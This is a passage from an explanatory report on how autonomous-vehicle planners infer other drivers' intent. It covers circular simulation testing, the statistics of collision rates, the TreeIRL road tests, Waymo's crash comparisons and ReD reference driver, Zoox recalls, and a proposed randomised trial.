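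The researchers examined collisions involving two planners, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. Two to four seconds before a collision, the probe's signal for the area around the ego vehicle was weak and spread out. It became strong only in the last second, which is usually too late. A car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² for one second is still moving at 7 m/s.

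This fits the idea that planners can score well without anticipating what other drivers will do. However, the analysis covered only runs that ended in a collision, so it does not show whether the signal came earlier when a planner avoided a collision. The planner trained by reinforcement learning also crashed too rarely to support clear conclusions.

A second experiment removed other cars from the scene. This should make driving easier, but the planners left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals. They had apparently learned to use the other cars as cues for where to drive. More training data reduced the problem.

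The researchers also altered the networks' internal predictions directly, either correcting a wrong prediction about another car or making the car appear to be heading into the ego vehicle's path. The ego vehicle's plan, as decoded by a probe, changed in 113 of 181 cases across the two planners and SMART, the traffic model that INTERACT uses. The new plan was often safer. This is some evidence that better predictions would improve planning, although only 34 of the cases involved correcting a real mistake and the cars did not drive the altered plans.

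### Circular testing

A test is circular if the simulated drivers follow the same model that the planner assumes. Suppose a planner assumes that 98% of drivers who slow down beside it will yield. With the penalties from section 6, merging then has an average penalty of 2 and waiting has a penalty of 5, so the planner merges. If the simulator also uses 98%, merging will appear to be the right choice. If only 80% of real drivers yield after slowing, the average penalty for merging is actually 20, but the simulated average will stay near 2 however many runs are made.

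Many of the tests in earlier sections are partly circular. In the freeway study in section 6, the planners had the formulas that controlled the other drivers, but not the drivers' traits. PDM-Closed also generates its own paths with the IDM and is then tested in nuPlan among drivers that follow the IDM. INTERACT predicts other drivers with SMART, while the benchmark moves them with the IDM, so its tests avoid this problem.

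The problem affects an otherwise impressive result from August 2026. In *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues trained a car to drive on a simulated three-lane German motorway. One part of the system decides every 2 s whether to change lanes, and another sets the acceleration every 0.1 s. Both receive forecasts of where the cars ahead will be in one and two seconds.

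The new system had a collision rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.7% to 2.7% for four other learned planners. The planner with the 0.7% rate was also much slower, averaging 78 km/h against the new system's 159 km/h. In a harder test, where a car 100 to 300 m ahead braked to a standstill, the new system collided in 1.0% of runs, while two of the other planners collided in 24.1% and 24.8%. All four of the other planners used their published settings, so some might have done better with tuning.

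The forecasts seem to account for much of the difference, since the collision rate in ordinary traffic was 2.6% without them. But each forecast starts from the IDM, and the system judges lane changes with MOBIL, the lane-changing model from section 2. The simulated drivers follow the same two models, with the same parameter values. When the researchers tested the forecasts on recorded human drivers, the average error was 4.4 m.

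A plain IDM and MOBIL driver had no collisions in ordinary traffic, although at 147 km/h it was slower than the new system. It followed the same rules as the drivers around it, so its record may show only that such drivers rarely crash into one another. Fang and colleagues fitted the models' parameters to real motorway traffic, which makes the speeds and distances more realistic but does not add behaviour that the formulas leave out, such as a driver looking at a phone.

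### How much a low collision rate proves

Even without circularity, a test needs many runs to measure rare events. If the true collision rate is *p*, the chance of completing *n* independent runs without a collision is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/*n*:

| Runs without a collision | The true rate could still be as high as |
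|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

In the on-ramp tests by Mustafa's team, the new planner had no collisions in 20 runs, but 20 runs are so few that its true collision rate could easily have been above the 10% recorded for predict-then-plan.

Fang and colleagues mention 1,000 runs for the braking test but give no number for ordinary traffic. In the braking test, their planner's 1.0% collision rate means about 10 collisions, compared with about 240 to 250 for the rival planners, a difference far too large to be chance. If they also made 1,000 runs in ordinary traffic, 0.1% is a single collision, and the true rate could be as high as 0.47%. Their planner's lead over the one with seven collisions would then be suggestive but not conclusive.

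Each run covers only 420 m of road, so 1,000 runs amount to 420 km. A planner that completed them all without a collision could still crash as often as once every 140 km. To show that it crashes less than once in a million kilometres, engineers would need about 7 million runs without a collision. Those runs would still measure its crash rate only among simulated drivers.

### Choosing better simulated drivers

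Testing a planner against simulated drivers with different assumptions makes the test less circular. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did this for motorway merges in *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021), when the other car in such tests usually followed a fixed path. Their simplest drivers keep to a fixed speed profile, as an inattentive person might. The next kind expects the merging car to keep to a fixed speed profile too, and plans around it. The most sophisticated expect the merging car to plan around them, and their social value orientation can range from selfish to almost entirely altruistic. The software tests a few combinations of driver and starting position, estimates where the planner is weakest and concentrates further tests there. This method found a wider range of failures than other ways of choosing tests. BehaviorBench's varied drivers serve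 a similar purpose.

How closely a driver model resembles human drivers depends on how researchers measure it. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, October 2026) compared eight driver models. Three were rule-based, three had learned from recordings of German motorways, and two accelerated and steered at random. One of the learned models came closest to real drivers on the distributions of speed, acceleration and following distance, but its crash rate was 63%, compared with 0.06% for the IDM. A model can therefore match these statistics and still behave in ways that almost never occur on real roads. Peng and colleagues guard against this by also counting collisions. The ego vehicle collided in 1.45% of cases in their learned traffic and 1.53% in replayed traffic, compared with 2.33% in IDM traffic.

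A realistic driver model is not necessarily the best one to train with. Jiang and colleagues trained a driving policy with each of the eight models, then tested every policy with versions of all eight fitted to other recordings. Training with the crash-prone model produced the best policy, or very nearly the best. Among IDM drivers, policies trained with five of the other models did better than the policy trained with the IDM. The researchers suspect that a policy learns to handle more situations when it trains with difficult drivers, provided that their behaviour still has some structure. Policies trained with the random drivers did poorly.

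No measure of realism reliably identified the best training partner. The average match on driving features identified it for the motorway, but in a second task, where a robot takes an object from a person, the same kind of measure ranked the worst one highest. Developers therefore need to judge a training partner by testing the planner trained with it. Realism matters more in the final test, because that test is meant to show how the planner will perform among real drivers.

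### What tests with people add

People can respond in ways that nobody programmed, and they change their behaviour over repeated encounters, as Sagheb's participants did. An IDM driver follows the same rule in every encounter. Participants can also report that a merge felt rude or frightening even when it caused no hard braking.

The main limitation is the small number of participants. Sadigh's test of probing had eight, and Sagheb's driving experiment had 20. The calculation for collision-free runs applies here too, so if none of 20 participants reacts in a certain way, up to 14% of drivers still might. Repeating the merge 25 times with the same people shows how they adapt, but does not make the group more representative. Most of these tests also take place in a driving simulator, where a crash does no harm, so participants may refuse to yield for longer than they would on the road.

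Tests with human participants are a poor way to measure collision rates, but they are a good way to check a driver model. If 70% of simulated drivers open a gap and only 40% of participants do, engineers can correct the model before running a million more simulations.

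## What driving on public roads shows

On public roads the other drivers are real, so the results do not depend on a model of how drivers behave. But crashes are rare, and the results reflect the whole vehicle, including its sensors, maps and safety layer, so a good record does not by itself show that the planner infers intent well.

### TreeIRL in Las Vegas

Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, compared four planners on the same model of car in Las Vegas traffic. They work at Motional, which develops self-driving cars. Their new planner, TreeIRL, combines Monte Carlo tree search with preferences learned from human drivers:

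1. A neural network forecasts where nearby road users will go over the next 8 s, and the planner keeps only the most likely path for each.
2. The tree search tries sequences of speed changes against these forecasts. It rewards progress and comfort, and penalises collisions and small gaps.
3. TreeIRL keeps 100 promising sequences, not just the best next action.
4. A second network, trained by inverse reinforcement learning on 1,360 hours of expert driving, picks the most human-like one.

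TreeIRL controls only the car's speed along the centre of its lane, and the other cars in its forecasts do not react to it. It is therefore a predict-then-plan system that acts on the most likely intent, and its results provide no evidence about negotiating a merge.

In 7,051 nuPlan scenarios with replayed traffic, TreeIRL and four of the six planners it was compared with caused collisions in about 1% of runs. Of the other two, the Intelligent Driver Model caused collisions in 2% and a planner trained by imitation in 5%. On 134 difficult cut-ins, TreeIRL collided in 19%, compared with 31% for the same tree search without the learned scorer. DriveIRL, Motional's earlier planner, collided in 34%, and in 16% with a safety filter.

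These last four planners then drove on public roads with a safety driver ready to take over. The published rates give these counts:

| Planner | Miles driven | Safety takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 15 | 17.9 |
| Tree search without the scorer | 115.8 | 15 | 7.7 |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 87.9 | 13 | 6.8 |
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 45 | 1.4 |

The "500+ miles" in the paper's abstract covers all four planners, and TreeIRL drove half of that distance. The top two rows give the most informative comparison, because those planners used the same search and the same path-smoothing software. The difference between them is probably too large to be due to chance, so the learned scorer seems to have helped. None of TreeIRL's takeovers was for a cut-in or for getting too close to the car ahead, and four were for traffic lights. Takeovers depend on the safety driver's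 judgement, though, and when Tomov and colleagues later simulated these situations, a substantial number would not have ended in a collision without the takeover.

The test provides almost no evidence about how often the planner would crash, since the safety driver was there to prevent crashes. Even 268 miles without a crash or a safety driver would be compatible with one crash every 90 miles, by the calculation in section 8. Human drivers in the cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates are in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, by the company's estimate. A planner would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it did better than they do.

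### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has driven far enough to make that comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo publishes these crash rates per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

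The first row represents about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a reliable comparison.

The human crash rates come from police reports and mileage data for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these rates toward the districts where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Crashes count regardless of fault. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and the human drivers include drunk and distracted ones.

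Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, broke down an earlier 56.7 million miles by type of crash. In the latest figures, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 12 sideways crashes, such as those during lane changes, compared with 68 for human drivers. Drivers most need to judge one another's intent in these situations, so the figures are consistent with good inference of intent. But a car that never runs a red light and watches every direction at once would also avoid many of these crashes, even without good inference.

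Independent researchers broadly agree with Waymo. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes up to the end of 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by car insurers. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. By this subjective but sensible test, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. A car has less control over the driver behind it, although unexpected braking can contribute to such crashes.

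The two analyses differ most on San Francisco. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes there, 90%, while IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a 35% reduction in reportable crashes. The analyses counted different crashes over different periods, but their different human benchmarks probably also contribute to the gap. Waymo weighted the human crash rate towards the busy streets its cars use, while IIHS used the average for the whole urban area.

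Gizmodo reports criticism that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the supporting research and that most of the miles were in cities, not on freeways. Waymo replied that the papers were peer-reviewed and the raw data are available. The small share of freeway miles limits where the results apply but does not make the comparison unfair, because the human rates also exclude freeways. A harder objection is that beating the average driver is too low a bar. According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman would compare Waymo with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to context, for example by slowing near a school at drop-off time.

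### ReD, a simulated careful driver

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced its Reference Driver (ReD), a software model meant to represent an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. An earlier model, NIEON, estimates when such a driver would react to a threat. ReD also estimates how the driver would respond, such as by braking, swerving or both. Waymo can run ReD through the same simulated conflict as its own driving software and compare the outcomes.

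*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver that predicts several paths another vehicle might take. At first it gives more weight to paths that obey the rules, and it relaxes this assumption once the vehicle breaks a rule. As the driver's current plan starts to look dangerous, a measure of "surprise" builds up until it triggers a new plan. In one run at 15 m/s, a car 1.5 s ahead braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 s to detect the braking, 0.6 s to select a response and 0.2 s to move its foot to the brake.

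The researchers compared the model with people in three situations: a car ahead brakes, an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane, and a car turns into the driver's path without yielding. They adjusted the model by hand to fit the first two. In the third, its median reaction times were still generally within 0.2 s of those of people in a driving simulator.

The model also reproduced human failures. When an oncoming car headed straight for the driver at a shallow angle, most participants crashed, and so did the model in 82% of runs. Removing the model's assumption that others will follow the rules prevented nearly every crash at the intersection, but it also made the model far too cautious in ordinary traffic, much like the planners in section 7 that guard against every possible movement.

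ReD therefore tests whether a car avoids a crash as well as a careful person could. This standard is demanding in some situations but easy to meet where most people fail to avoid a crash. Waymo states that ReD can also model how a driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts altogether. The evidence for this is weaker, because all three comparisons with people began with another vehicle doing something dangerous. ReD's research model also assumes that the other vehicle never reacts to the driver, so it cannot be used to assess merges in which each driver waits to see what the other will do.

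*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used the older NIEON model as a benchmark in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes. Across 16 conflicts that other drivers had started, Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%.

### When a robotaxi misjudged another driver

Fleet averages do not show how individual crashes happened. The clearest documented case of a wrong inference is an April 2025 crash in Las Vegas involving a robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox. According to the company's account in Carrier Management (2025), the robotaxi predicted that a car approaching from the side would keep going, so it slowed and steered right. The car instead stopped to yield, and the robotaxi braked hard but hit it.

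Zoox then recalled the software in 270 vehicles. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the company gives the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction" of the other vehicle's behaviour at speeds over 40 mph. The risk was greatest with cars that creep out of a driveway and eventually stop. This is the overconfidence described in section 7, and here the other driver unexpectedly cooperated by stopping. At 40 mph, a car needs about 20 m to stop even when braking at 8 m/s², so it has to allow early for the other car either stopping or continuing to pull out, as a contingency plan would.

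Excessive caution can also cause crashes. A Zoox chronology filed with NHTSA describes a test vehicle in Las Vegas in April 2024 that braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it. A motorcyclist, apparently trying to overtake, hit the vehicle from behind. The chronology does not establish that the software misread the cyclist's intent, but the crash illustrates the danger of needless braking described in section 7.

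Zoox issued another recall in December 2025 because its vehicles sometimes crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) warns that a vehicle might stop in front of oncoming traffic and that an oncoming road user might not notice or react. The stated defect is the lane crossing, not a wrong forecast of what others will do, but the danger still depends on whether the other road user responds in time.

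Other failures have little to do with intent. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes how a stopped Zoox vehicle could lose track of a person lying beside it and drive off. Better inference of intent would not help if the software no longer detects the person. In July 2026, Teoh and colleagues noted that the National Transportation Safety Board had opened an investigation into a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Counting that crash as a failure to infer intent would be premature until investigators establish a cause.

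### Why fleet records cannot isolate intent inference

Waymo's cars might crash less often than people even if their software could not infer intent, because the software cannot be drunk or distracted and obeys the speed limit. We cannot tell from the driving record how much less often they would crash, because no comparable fleet has driven without inferring intent.

The other parts of the system also change over time. Waymo credits its combination of cameras, lidar and radar, its detailed maps, larger AI models and realistic simulation in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). It also describes a separate safety layer. If that layer stops the car in time after the planner misjudges a driver, the planner's mistake doesn't appear in the crash statistics.

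Waymo's crash figures combine many software releases, and its cars can contact remote staff for help in unusual situations. The company also chooses where to operate. A difference in crashes between an old release and a new one could therefore come from a better predictor, better sensors or easier streets.

Researchers cannot compare crash rates across robotaxi companies. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that other companies do not publish their mileage as Waymo does, so their crash rates cannot be calculated. IIHS wants NHTSA to require this disclosure. Scanlon notes that for some technologies, only the developers have the data needed to trace performance.

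Mileage alone would still say little about planners. Crash records leave out a car that waits too long at a junction or gives up on a merge, so a planner could improve its record by refusing to negotiate. Companies would also need to disclose:

- which software version drove each mile, and what changed between versions
- how many merges, lane changes and turns across traffic the cars attempted, completed and abandoned
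- what the planner believed about the other road user in the seconds before a crash or hard braking
- when the safety layer or remote staff stepped in

Researchers could then check the planner's probabilities against what drivers did. They could also see whether the planner's errors led to crashes or whether another part of the system corrected them.

### A trial that could isolate it

An operator could get stronger evidence by randomly assigning each car one of two software versions every morning. Both versions would use the same sensors, maps, safety layer and rules for remote help, but one planner would receive beliefs about other drivers' intent and the other only constant-speed forecasts. The Las Vegas test came close to this design when it compared tree search with and without the learned scorer.

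Injury crashes would be a poor outcome to measure in a trial because they are so rare. At Waymo's current injury crash rate, a trial would need about a billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference, almost four times the distance Waymo's cars have driven so far. If the outcome were something that happens once every 20 miles, such as another driver braking hard for the car, about 14,000 miles would be enough. The trial should also measure delays and abandoned merges.

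Testing a deliberately weakened planner around people who had not agreed to take part would be hard to justify. A closed track with hired drivers is a better place to start. Waymo (2022) already tests its software on set scenarios, such as a car that suddenly changes lanes. For this trial, a driver could creep out of a driveway, as in the situation that led to the Zoox recall, and then stop or pull out depending on a coin toss. In other runs, drivers could respond to a merging car however they liked, with a small payment for arriving early to give them a reason not to yield. If both versions of the planner proved safe on the track, researchers could then compare them on public roads with safety drivers.
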